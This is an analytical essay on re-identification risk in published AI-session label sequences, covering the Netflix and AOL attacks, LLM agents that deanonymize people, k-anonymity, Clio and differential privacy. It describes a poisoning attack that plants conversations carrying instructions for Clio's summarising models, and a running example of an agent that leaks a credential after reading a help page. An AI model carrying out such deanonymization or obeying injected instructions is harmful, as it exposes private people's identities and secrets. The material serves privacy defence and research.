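Nobody appears to have published a study measuring how easily someone could be identified from the label sequences of ordinary AI sessions. The argument that short sequences are fairly safe, but long or linked ones are not, therefore rests on simple arithmetic and on analogies with hospital, loan and phone data.

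The closest test is about catching attackers. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a gateway that connects all of a hypothetical company's AI agents could link sessions that come from the same attacker. The researchers generated 2,000 artificial sessions with about seven tool events each, close to the length of the running example. A program then scored the similarity of every pair of sessions from an attack campaign. Success is measured by AUC, the chance that a pair from the same attacker scores higher than a pair from different attackers, so guessing gives 0.5.

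The sequence of tools, along with whether each call succeeded, reached 0.784 without any text. Prompt style reached 0.707 and timing only 0.562. The low timing score doesn't contradict the phone study, because timing here mostly means the gaps between an agent's tool calls rather than a teenager's weekly routine. The timing score also comes from artificial delays.

There are good reasons to discount the AUC of 0.784 as evidence of a privacy risk. Park and colleagues gave each artificial attacker its own tool preferences, so they built some of the pattern into the data. When they ran real agents in two software frameworks and removed the prompts, the scores fell to 0.564 and 0.581, not much better than guessing. A decent AUC also doesn't mean that anyone can pick the right pairs out of a large file. Even with the prompts included, only five of the 100 highest-scoring pairs in the artificial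 data were true pairs, though there were 1,728 true pairs among about two million candidates.

Studies of ordinary users have used text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI company could recognise known users who had switched to an anonymous service. The program compared the content of new prompts with each user's earlier ones. It correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of about 30 coding-agent users, and for up to 10 percent of WildChat users. At the same setting, it also wrongly identified up to 10 percent of the people it had no history for as known users. Rewriting the prompts to disguise their style made little difference, probably because the subject matter stayed the same. Labels remove most of the subject matter, so they should protect users better than rewriting does, but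 the experiment doesn't show by how much.

The analogies probably exaggerate the risk in one respect. A patient's sequence describes what happened to the patient, and an app log describes what its owner did, but many of the labels in an agent session describe the agent's choices. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) reviews evidence that an agent's procedure reflects its model, and that the same model behaves quite differently inside different software. An agent may also take different steps when given the same request twice. A session can therefore be unique without revealing any habit of the user. The programmer's colleagues are also unlikely to know how many files the agent read before it leaked the key, and are more likely to remember the leak and the angry message that followed.

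A direct test may not need new data. Pham and colleagues grouped 3,989 coding-agent conversations from 146 users, using GitHub usernames where possible. A researcher could replace the text of each session with labels, split each user's sessions into two halves and try to match the halves, first using single sessions and then using all the sessions in each half joined together.

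## When does a unique record lead to a named person?

Suppose the session with the leaked key is the only one of its kind in a published file. The row contains no name, so to link it to the programmer, an outsider needs auxiliary information, meaning facts about the programmer that also appear in the record. The row has to be unique on those facts. If three rows fit everything the outsider knows, the outsider can only guess between them, however much they differ in other ways. The outsider also needs some reason to think the programmer's session is in the file, since a stranger's session may look the same.

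### The Netflix attack

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and left only the ratings and dates. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed how someone who knew a few of the films a subscriber had rated could find that subscriber's record and see their other ratings.

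Their method starts by scoring every record in the file against the films the outsider knows about. A record gets points for each of those films, and more if its rating and date are close to what the outsider remembers. A date that is off by a week lowers the score but doesn't rule the record out, so the outsider's memory can be imprecise. Rarely rated films count for more because the method multiplies each film's points by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore has 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000.

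Some record always scores highest, even if the person isn't in the file. The method therefore divides the gap between the best and second-best scores by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is 1.5 or less, it reports no match. This check mattered because Netflix had published the ratings of only about an eighth of its subscribers. When Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted a target's record and ran the search again, the method usually returned no match.

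Eight film ratings were enough to pick out 99 percent of records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to 14 days out. For 68 percent, two ratings with dates within three days were enough. For the rest, those two ratings narrowed the file to the equivalent of about eight equally likely candidates. Even without dates, six correct films out of eight picked out 84 percent of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

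In those tests the "known" films came from the Netflix file itself. Narayanan and Shmatikov also ran a much smaller test with real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people often rate films under their own names. They found two apparent matches. The best-matching Netflix records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up, while the gap for nearly every other user was no more than 2. They couldn't confirm either match, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be coincidence. One user's Netflix ratings pointed to political and religious views that the public ratings didn't reveal.

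The same scoring would work on label sequences. "Credential read" would count for much more than "file read", and a colleague who misremembered one step could still find the right row. But the attack also depended on IMDb, a public site that had the same films alongside people's names. Few people publish the steps their coding agents took, though a transcript that a programmer shared online would serve the same purpose.

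### The AOL search logs

Also in 2006, the internet company AOL published the searches of more than 650,000 users, with code numbers in place of their names. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one of the users. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) explain in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* that her searches included the name of her town and even her own name, so the reporters didn't need a scoring method to identify her.

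Replacing text with labels prevents this kind of identification. A search history reduced to "web search, web search, web search" would have been useless to the reporters. The method used on the Netflix data would still work, because it needs no text.

### What AI agents change

Both attacks took skilled people considerable work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could do the same from plain instructions. For the Netflix test, they drew three samples of 1,000 subscribers and gave the agents a few ratings from each target, with dates off by up to 21 days and half of the ratings off by a star. With two ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 found it 53 percent of the time, and its results varied widely between samples. With four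 or more ratings, every method exceeded 90 percent. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, so an outsider could probably do better today.

The agents had one advantage that a real outsider might lack, which is that the right record was always among the 1,000 candidates. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for what happens without that guarantee. Let π be the share of targets who are in the data at all. Of those, the attacker matches a share T correctly and a share W to the wrong record. Of the people who aren't in the data, the attacker matches a share F to somebody anyway. The share of all the attacker's matches that are correct is then

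πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 50 percent, and W and F are 5 percent each. If every target is in the file, 91 percent of the matches are correct. If only one target in a hundred is in the file, the figure drops to 9 percent. Someone who tried to match every accounting firm in the country to a file of incidents would therefore get mostly false matches.

Lermen and colleagues rate the attacker's chances higher. They matched Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, and estimate that if only one target in 10,000 had a match, an attacker could still find 9 percent of the matchable users, with 90 percent of matches correct. By their own formula, that requires F to be about one in a million. Their test included only about 5,000 people without a match, so the estimate must depend on finding no false matches among them. The test could easily have found none even if F were one in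 10,000, and more than nine in ten matches would then be wrong.

Ko and colleagues also gave 40 AOL search histories to an agent with web access, and it named ten people whose identities they could confirm from public evidence. They had removed histories in which users searched for their own names, but had picked ones with repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or interests. The result is therefore not a success rate for AOL users in general.

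Conversations about AI can identify people in the same way. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing identifying details. Ko and colleagues' agent identified six of the scientists interviewed, mostly by matching their research methods to published papers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) later tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53 matches, including some where the agent only narrowed the search to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

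The evidence from ordinary chat logs is more limited. Ko and colleagues selected 30 conversations with personal content from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, and the agent identified one person. The logs came from their own group, which had at most twelve possible users. The researchers also excluded sessions that were mostly about debugging, which is what the programmer in the running example was doing.

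All of these attacks on interviews and chats relied on details that labels remove. Two other tests used structured data, which is closer to an incident record. In the first, Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of ten-row tables with exactly one person in common and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared person in 70 to 80 percent of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25 percent. An analyst who asks an agent to look for trends in an incident file and a customer list might therefore get a name without asking for one, although real files are much longer than ten rows.

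In the second test, Thees, Müller and Templ (*Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, 2026) simulated three weeks of phone locations around the real homes and workplaces of 43 volunteers in Switzerland. Their agents turned the locations into addresses, then searched registers, company websites and social media. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. Each attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. The researchers had searched the web themselves and found that only 25 of the volunteers were fully identifiable. The agents did best with people listed in a public residential register.

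A home address leads to a name because registers and directories connect the two, but no directory connects a label such as "credential read" to a person. An outsider who has a sequence of these labels can therefore use a cheap AI agent to identify someone only if somebody has kept another account of the same events.

### Who could recognise the leaked-key session?

The programmer's employer probably has such an account. Network logs typically keep times and destinations, so the accounting firm's log may show that the programmer's computer contacted an unfamiliar server at 14:32 on 9 March. If the incident file has only one record from a small accounting firm that month with "data sent outside", the firm's IT manager can match it to the log entry. The log already shows whose computer it was, but if the connection was encrypted, it wouldn't show what left the firm. The record adds that the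 agent had just read a credential and that the user noticed and objected. These details could be awkward for a programmer who hadn't reported the leak.

The victims of the incident include any clients whose invoices the key unlocked. A client who receives a forged invoice in April knows which accountant to suspect and roughly when the trouble began, and has good reason to believe that the incident is in the file. The person who received the stolen key knows more, including whose key it was and the minute it arrived. From the record, that person would learn mainly that the user had noticed, and that the firm had therefore probably changed the key.

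The programmer might also complain online that an agent had read a help page and then sent the firm's key to a stranger. That sentence reveals three labels in the right order, and the post is dated. If the programmer posts under a real name, readers can find the row, but they already know most of what is in it. The row is more dangerous if the programmer uses a pseudonym, because fields such as "accounting" and "fewer than ten staff" narrow the search for the programmer. An agent could then go through the pseudonym's other posts. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 226 of 338 users of the forum Hacker News this way, for $1 to $4 each, after the researchers had removed direct identifiers from their profiles. But those users had all linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous.

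Advertising and analytics companies could hold matching information too, because many chatbot sites run their tracking scripts. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) examined 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. Twenty-one sent trackers conversation titles, which usually summarise the user's request, and nine sent the exact text of prompts. Among the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 leaked titles or prompts, and on eight of these a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 of 20 chatbots shared a conversation's web address or identifier with outside companies, and that three sent readable conversation text to a Microsoft analytics service. Private chat modes reduced the tracking substantially. Tracking practices also change quickly, since ChatGPT and Grok had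 removed the trackers in question before Bekos and colleagues ran their second experiment.

Both studies looked at websites, and Bekos and colleagues left out coding assistants, so neither shows what a tracker would collect from the programmer's agent. If the programmer had used a chatbot in a browser, a tracker might have collected an email address, an exact time and a title such as "Fix invoice upload script". These details would fit every record from March that begins with "code request", so they would hardly help the tracking company find the right one. But if the record included the exact time or the conversation's identifier, the company could connect it to the email address at once.

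### How often does this happen in practice?

Some researchers think that uniqueness figures and demonstrations like the Netflix attack overstate the danger. El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 successful attacks on real data, which identified 26 percent of records on average. Only two of the 14 involved data de-identified to an existing standard. Of those two, the one on health data identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013 percent.

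That data met the American "Safe Harbor" rule for health records, which requires the removal of 18 kinds of detail, including every part of a date except the year. The Netflix data would have failed because of its dates, and the running example would fail because it gives the month. One low result for health records doesn't show that long label sequences would be equally safe. El Emam and his three co-authors on the review all consult on de-identification. He also founded a company called Privacy Analytics, which the paper didn't mention until El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) published a *Correction*.

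In *Why a Systems-Science Perspective is Needed to Better Inform Data Privacy* (2016), the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones similarly argues that the law professor Paul Ohm's warning about linkage ignores how well modern statistical methods can de-identify data. Ohm had warned that each successful linkage would make the next one easier, until everyone's secrets ended up in one "database of ruin". *Meet the New "De-identification Deniers"* (2014), from the American technology think tank ITIF, compares attacks on badly prepared data to burglaries of unlocked houses, which don't prove that the burglar can pick locks.

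The two sides have also argued about what the Netflix attack proved. Two sceptics, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro, pointed out that it identified only two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004 percent. Narayanan and Felten object in *No silver bullet* that the original paper was a proof of concept and had warned against drawing percentages from it. Barth-Jones also asked for a correction when Jerome's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification* used the same figure. They are right that the figure is meaningless, because the researchers tried to find only a few dozen people, or 50 according to El Emam and colleagues. Even if all 50 were Netflix subscribers, a random one-eighth sample would include only about six of them, so finding two was a considerable success, though the test was far too small to give a rate.

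A shortage of published attacks is also weak evidence of safety. Researchers carried out 11 of the 14 attacks in the review, and they had a reason to publish. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that someone with worse motives would keep an attack secret, and mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) argue in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that whoever holds the data should therefore have to prove that nobody can link it to individuals.

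The falling cost of linking weakens another part of the sceptics' case. The overall risk depends on how likely somebody is to try and how likely they are to succeed, and El Emam and colleagues note the usual assumption that poor odds deter people from trying. Poor odds deter people less when an attempt costs two dollars. At the average price Thees and colleagues paid, running an agent on each record in a file of 500 incidents would cost about $1,120. AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests were open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without the developer's supervision.

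The sceptics are probably right that strangers can't identify anyone from a short label sequence with no exact time or user number, because they have nothing to match it against. The sceptics' case is weaker for colleagues, clients and employers, who may recognise the incident without an agent or any technical skill. A review of published attacks would miss these cases, because people who recognise a colleague's mistake in a file don't publish papers about it. Restricting access helps only partly. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* argues that a secure environment can stop researchers from bringing in a second dataset to match against the first, but it can't stop an approved reader from recognising an incident they remember.

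## Does hiding each record among k others protect the user?

The programmer's clients and colleagues can pick out the leaked-key session because no other record fits what they know. Under k-anonymity, they would find at least k matching records. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) sets out this rule and calls the fields that have to match quasi-identifiers. These are fields that an outsider could also learn from another source, such as a postcode or a date of birth.

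### Making five sessions match

Publishers usually combine generalisation, which replaces a value with a broader one, and suppression, which leaves out a value or a whole record. The invented example below uses k = 2 and treats every label as a quasi-identifier.

| Session | Original sequence | Published sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | code request, credential read, data sent outside | code request, file or credential read, data sent outside |
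| 2 | code request, file read, data sent outside | code request, file or credential read, data sent outside |
| 3 | code request, file changed, test run | code request, file changed, test run |
| 4 | code request, file changed, test run | code request, file changed, test run |
| 5 | code request, web page read, user objects | (left out) |

Sessions 3 and 4 already match. Sessions 1 and 2 differ only in their second label, so the publisher merges "file read" and "credential read". Session 5 resembles no other session, so the publisher removes it, along with the only sign that a user complained.

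Sweeney assumes that each row belongs to a different person, which often isn't true of sessions. If sessions 1 and 2, whose rows match only each other, come from the same programmer, the match doesn't hide that programmer. A publisher of incident records would have to count users instead of rows, or employers if the aim is to hide the employer.

Sweeney also assumes that the publisher can tell which fields outsiders might know. This is difficult for a label sequence because different people know different steps. A colleague may remember that the user objected, while someone reading the firm's network log can see that data left the firm. It is therefore safest to treat every label as a quasi-identifier.

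### When the whole group shares the secret

A reader may learn a sensitive detail without finding the right row if every matching row contains it, as with the four accounting-firm records that all showed a leaked credential. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, give the example of Bob, a 31-year-old whose neighbour sees an ambulance take him away. The hospital publishes a 4-anonymous table of its patients, and Bob's age and postcode fit four rows. All four patients have cancer, so the neighbour knows that Bob does too.

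Chance alone can produce such groups. Suppose a table has 60,000 people in groups of five, and a secret field with three equally likely values. The probability that all five members of a group share a value is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or one in 81. In about 148 of the 12,000 groups, everyone would share a value, which would reveal it for about 740 people. The table of sessions has the same weakness, because both members of the first group sent data outside.

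Outside knowledge can expose a person even when the records in their group are more varied. In another example from the same paper, every record in a Japanese patient's group lists either heart disease or a viral infection. Heart disease is rare among Japanese people, so a friend can be fairly sure the patient has a viral infection.

Machanavajjhala and colleagues' remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain varied secret values. In one version, the entropy of the values in each group must be at least that of ℓ equally common values. But if every record in a file describes a credential leak, no grouping can add variety, so the secret is whether the firm is in the file at all.

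### Why long sequences resist grouping

Charu Aggarwal argued in 2005 that k-anonymity destroys more information as the number of fields grows. Card customers with dozens of purchases are hard to hide for the same reason. A sequence of twenty labels amounts to twenty fields if an outsider might know any of the steps.

A long agent session is likely to be unique even among a million sessions, so a file of 500 reports would rarely contain an exact match for it. In the emergency-room log, most patients had a unique sequence, so a publisher who dropped every unique sequence would lose most of the patients.

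PRETSA, which Fahrenkrog-Petersen, van der Aa and Weidlich published in 2019, adapts k-anonymity to event logs. It arranges the cases' sequences of activities in a tree, where cases that begin the same way share a branch. If too few cases follow a branch, it moves them to a similar one and changes their recorded activities to match. It also limits how much a group's recorded durations can reveal.

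This removes the rare sequences. Analysts studying how a hospital usually treats its patients may not need them, but an incident investigator would. In the table, PRETSA could turn session 1 into a copy of session 2, so the published record would show an ordinary file read where the agent had read a credential. The label "file or credential read" is less specific but accurate.

### Two safe files can add up to an unsafe one

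*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes Alice, a 28-year-old who has visited two hospitals in the same city. Four rows in one hospital's table could be hers, and six in the other's. Her employer knows her age, her postcode and that she went to both hospitals. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both sets of rows, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table is k-anonymous.

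They tested this on two sets of census records, with occupation as the secret. From each set, they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. Comparing the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12 percent of the shared people in one dataset and 60 percent in the other. It narrowed the occupation to at most four possibilities for more than 60 percent and about 95 percent, respectively. These figures assume that the attacker knows who is in both samples and can always find the right group.

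Larger groups reduced the risk but made the data much less useful. In the dataset with more occupations, groups had about 45 members on average when k was 10. Adding ℓ-diversity (with ℓ = 5) raised the average to about 450, and t-closeness, which keeps each group's mix of secret values close to that of the whole table, raised it to almost 1,300. Both rules still allowed considerable leakage when Ganta and colleagues combined two releases.

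Sweeney had already warned about releasing several versions of the same data, and suggested that a publisher base each new version on its last. Separate organisations usually can't do that. For example, the AI developer, the maker of the agent software and the accounting firm might all report the same leak, each to a different body. Ganta and colleagues favour differential privacy, which still limits what an attacker learns when several releases overlap.

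### Undoing the blur

A broader label can reveal more than the publisher intends. If the publisher blurs no more than necessary, "file or credential read" means that exactly one of the first two agents read a credential, because the publisher would have kept the exact label if both had read the same kind of thing. If the user behind session 2 recognises the pair, they can use what their own agent read to work out the second label of session 1.

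Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, calls the recovery of blurred values "downcoding". The paper proves that for some data, downcoding works against every method that generalises along a fixed hierarchy and no further than necessary, even if every field is treated as a quasi-identifier. In one proof, the attacker almost always narrows down three-eighths of the fields in a fixed share of the records. Cohen constructed the data and hierarchies to make this work, and knows of no widely used software that guarantees the minimal blurring the proofs require. The proofs therefore don't establish how often downcoding would succeed on a real incident file, but they do mean that a publisher can't rely on k without considering the data.

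Cohen also attacked a real dataset. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform, using k = 5. They protected 17 sets of fields separately and did not check the sets in combination. One set listed the courses each student had joined. Each of the others covered a single course and included gender, birth year, country and the number of forum posts. Someone who knew all these facts could single out 33,925 students, or 7.1 percent. Many students had left personal details blank, but 9,125 were unique whatever the missing details were.

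Cohen then picked 135 distinctive students and searched for them on LinkedIn, where people list their course certificates. Three profiles matched, with an estimated 90 to 95 percent confidence. All three had failed to complete at least one course, which their profiles didn't mention. Three out of 135 is a low rate, especially for students chosen because they stood out, and Cohen wasn't allowed to contact them to check. But the universities had followed American education privacy rules with expert help, so sceptics can't dismiss this as another attack on poorly protected data.

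The edX file also fell short of the 5-anonymity it was meant to provide, because 245 students had a unique combination of courses. Cohen suspects that the universities first made the combinations 5-anonymous and then deleted rows for other reasons, which left some of the remaining students without enough matches. The same could happen to an incident file if users have their records deleted after publication.

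### Minimum group sizes for conversations

Anthropic's *Clio* applies part of this idea to text. A small model answers a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. The system groups similar answers, called facets, into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster. A model then grades the summaries for privacy and removes those that fail.

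Clio's developers considered k-anonymity and differential privacy but found both hard to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they relied on several imperfect layers of protection instead. The minimum cluster size resembles k, but the conversations in a cluster are similar rather than identical, so a summary can still describe something true of only one of them. The developers' definition of private information includes facts that identify a 15-person business, so it would cover the accounting firm. Their own audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries.

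In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies for the system, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions and received only categories and percentages. Anthropic has also published these outputs, so their privacy no longer depends on who the researchers are.

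A minimum group size doesn't protect a user if the group's summary quotes that user's record. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, then clustered them. When the summaries quoted example conversations, they leaked a planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster and filtering out recognisable strings reduced the leaks to zero, but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

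That zero is less reassuring because the filter included patterns for the planted strings. Mehta also tested the filter and the minimum group size only together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The minimum applied to conversations rather than people, so one busy user could have filled a group alone.

### What if the attacker supplies the crowd?

An outsider can exploit that gap. Suppose the minimum is 50 and the outsider knows roughly what the target asked. The outsider could submit 49 similar conversations from several accounts. If the system groups them with the target's conversation, the cluster reaches the minimum, but the target's is the only conversation the outsider didn't write. Any details the outsider didn't supply then come from the target.

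In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on a local copy of Clio. They wrote 100 artificial medical conversations and hid each in turn among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. The planted conversations also contained instructions meant to influence the models that extracted the facets and wrote the summaries.

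When Qwen models ran the system, the attack named a disease for 65 percent of targets, and 98 percent of those answers were right. With Claude models, which Clio's prompts were written for, it named one for only 17 percent of targets but was always right. Guessing from the known facts alone was right for 22 percent of all targets. When Claude models ran the system, the attack therefore didn't expose most people, but the attacker could trust the answers it gave.

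The attack succeeded much less often as the number of conversations grew. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could still extract the disease for 2 percent of targets.

Across all the models tested, the automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries that gave away a disease, and it gave more than half of them the best possible privacy rating. The checking model's rationale was that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information, which is the mistake that the concept of a quasi-identifier is meant to prevent.

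In a smaller test that is closer to the running example, Annamalai and colleagues created 100 coding requests, each containing a secret key, and assumed that the attacker knew the company's name and the type of app. The attack recovered 56 of the keys. However, the requests told the AI to reproduce the key exactly, which probably made the key more likely to appear in the facet.

### Anthropic's answer

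When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but commented on the scenario's feasibility. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and restrictions on access to the system.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a separate audit of the data from the three outside studies. A privacy team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the clusters. It identified none, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording remained in the description. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people used the project, but plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

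According to the appendix, an outsider could also plant conversations, but doing so would be far too difficult for the likely reward. Anthropic doesn't announce the period a study covers until afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant them or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, form a tight enough cluster and get past human reviewers.

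Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They argue that the audit didn't consider an attacker who had that knowledge and could plant conversations. The Imperial team couldn't have tested this attack, because it received clusters from a period that had already ended. Its result is good evidence about what someone can learn by reading the published data, but little evidence about what someone could have done by planting conversations beforehand.

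Even so, random sampling is a serious obstacle. Suppose a study samples one conversation in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 19,600 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and a target who had only one relevant conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of appearing. Knowing the study's design wouldn't change those odds. A target who had discussed the same illness in a hundred separate conversations would have about a 22 percent chance of appearing at least once.

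### Would the attack work on labels?

Fixed labels leave much less to extract than a written summary, which can repeat a disease or a secret key. Each entry in a label sequence can only be one of the twelve categories, so instructions hidden in a session might cause a model to choose the wrong label, but they couldn't make it publish the key.

Annamalai and colleagues make a similar point about OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations, which uses predefined categories and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. They consider open-ended extraction unlikely there, but still expect rare combinations of categories to stand out. They also think an attacker could use planted conversations to reach the threshold of 100, though they haven't tried it.

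Filling a group with fake records could also work on an incident file. Suppose the publisher releases a combination of fields and labels only if at least 25 records share it. A client wants to know whether the accounting firm's incident in March involved a leaked credential, and knows that no other small accounting firm reported anything that month. The client arranges 24 fake incidents with the fields "small accounting firm" and "March" and the labels "credential read, data sent outside". If the combination appears in the published file, the firm's record must be the twenty-fifth. If it doesn't appear, the firm had some other kind of incident. This takes more work than reading a diagnosis in a summary and reveals only one yes-or-no answer, but that may be all the client wants.

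Random sampling wouldn't hinder an attacker who submits fake records, because an incident file normally includes every reported case. But a fake incident takes more work than a fake conversation, and the developer may investigate it. Counting verified companies instead of accounts toward k would make the group harder to fake.

Fixed categories also make it easier to work out a suppressed number by subtraction. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. If the only other category is "high", the remaining conversation must belong there. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a harm unless it also reveals something about an identifiable person or group, which it might in a file of incidents from a small industry.

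Higher minimums would make both problems less likely, and Anthropic can use them because each of its studies has 250,000 conversations. But a file of 500 incidents with a minimum of 100 could show at most five groups, and a new kind of attack wouldn't appear in it until 100 users had suffered one.

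## Can label sequences be published with differential privacy?

A minimum group size can fail if an outsider fills the group with fake records or knows more than the publisher expected. Differential privacy avoids both problems because it makes no assumption about what the outsider knows. The publisher adds random noise so that the release would look much the same with or without any one person's data. The method works well for counts of common events but badly for sequences that only a few people share, and many incidents worth investigating produce such sequences.

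### How the guarantee works

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes an extra person. A randomised publishing method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets has the extra person. If δ is zero, one person's data can make any output at most e^ε times more likely, which is 1.1 times at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 times at ε = 1.

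Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the programmer's session is in a file. If δ is zero, reading the published version can raise that estimate to at most 11 percent at ε = 0.1, 23 percent at ε = 1 and 94 percent at ε = 5. A publisher who chooses a large ε can therefore satisfy the definition of differential privacy and still provide very little protection.

The other number, δ, allows a small chance that this limit fails. A method that published each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition. With δ = 0.01 and 500 users, it would expose five of them on average. *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* gives the usual advice that δ should be at most one divided by the number of records. At that maximum, the method would still expose one record on average, so the examples below use a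 δ of one in a million.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add Laplace noise to a count. This noise is centered on zero, and larger errors are exponentially less likely. If each person can change a count by at most one, the noise needs a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. The noise doesn't grow with the dataset, so an amount that makes a count of 2 unreliable is negligible in a count of 20,000.

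Separate releases use up a shared privacy budget because their values of ε add up. Two releases at ε = 1 still have a joint guarantee of ε = 2, unlike the two k-anonymous tables that together revealed Alice's diagnosis. But a company that publishes every month uses up the budget quickly. A user who appears in twelve monthly files, each at ε = 1, has a total guarantee of only ε = 12, which allows some outputs to become about 163,000 times more likely.

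### One session or one user?

As with k-anonymity, protecting each row doesn't fully protect a user who has several rows. If the publisher calculates the noise for one session, the guarantee hides only whether any single session is in the data. For a user with ten sessions, ε is ten times as large. At ε = 1 per session, including one session can make an output up to 2.7 times as likely, while including all ten can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely.

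To protect users at the stated ε, the publisher has to cap the number of sessions per user and add enough noise to hide all the sessions a user contributes. A cap of one needs the least noise but discards most of the data. If a user has 199 routine sessions and one in which the agent leaked a key, choosing one session at random keeps the leak only one time in 200.

Research papers often assume this problem away. *DPTraj-PM* (Wang and Kankanhalli, 2024) describes its method for location data as protecting users, but it assumes that each user contributes a single trajectory. This assumption is more reasonable for a file of incidents than for everyday sessions, since few users report several incidents. But the user's employer might report many, so hiding the accounting firm would require a cap on the number of incidents per firm.

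Incidents with a common cause are not independent of each other, which causes a similar difficulty. If one attack hits ten programmers at the same firm, removing one programmer's record leaves nine others that reveal what happened. *Differentially Private Trajectory Data Publication* (Chen, Fung and Desai, 2011) considers differential privacy appropriate for its transit data partly because passengers' trips are mostly independent.

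### Noise at every level of a tree

Chen and his co-authors were the first to publish a large set of real trajectories this way. Their method builds a prefix tree, which groups sequences that begin in the same way. For label sequences, it would work as follows:

1. Count the sessions that begin with each of the twelve labels, and add noise to each count.
2. Keep the labels whose noisy counts reach a cut-off, and discard the others.
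3. Split each surviving group by its second label, add noise again, and apply the same cut-off.
4. Repeat until the tree reaches a depth chosen in advance.

A session adds one to a single count at each level, so a tree twenty levels deep includes it in up to twenty counts, and the levels have to share the privacy budget. The groups within a level don't overlap, so each count can use its level's full share. If ε = 1 is split evenly, that share is 0.05, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.

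The cut-off is twice the standard deviation, or about 57 sessions. An empty branch has a 3.0 percent chance of passing it by luck, and a branch with one real session has a 3.1 percent chance. The published tree therefore contains some branches that no session followed, and a reader can't distinguish them from branches that one session followed.

The fake branches are necessary because, if only real branches could survive, the presence of a rare one would prove that somebody's session had followed it. But the publisher can't list every possible sequence and add noise to its count, because twelve labels allow almost four billion trillion sequences of twenty steps. The tree avoids most of this work by extending only the branches that survive.

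The noise can also produce impossible results, such as more sessions in a branch than in the group it came from. Chen and his co-authors adjust the counts to remove these contradictions. The adjustment uses only the noisy numbers, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, and it reduced the average error by 30 to 74 percent.

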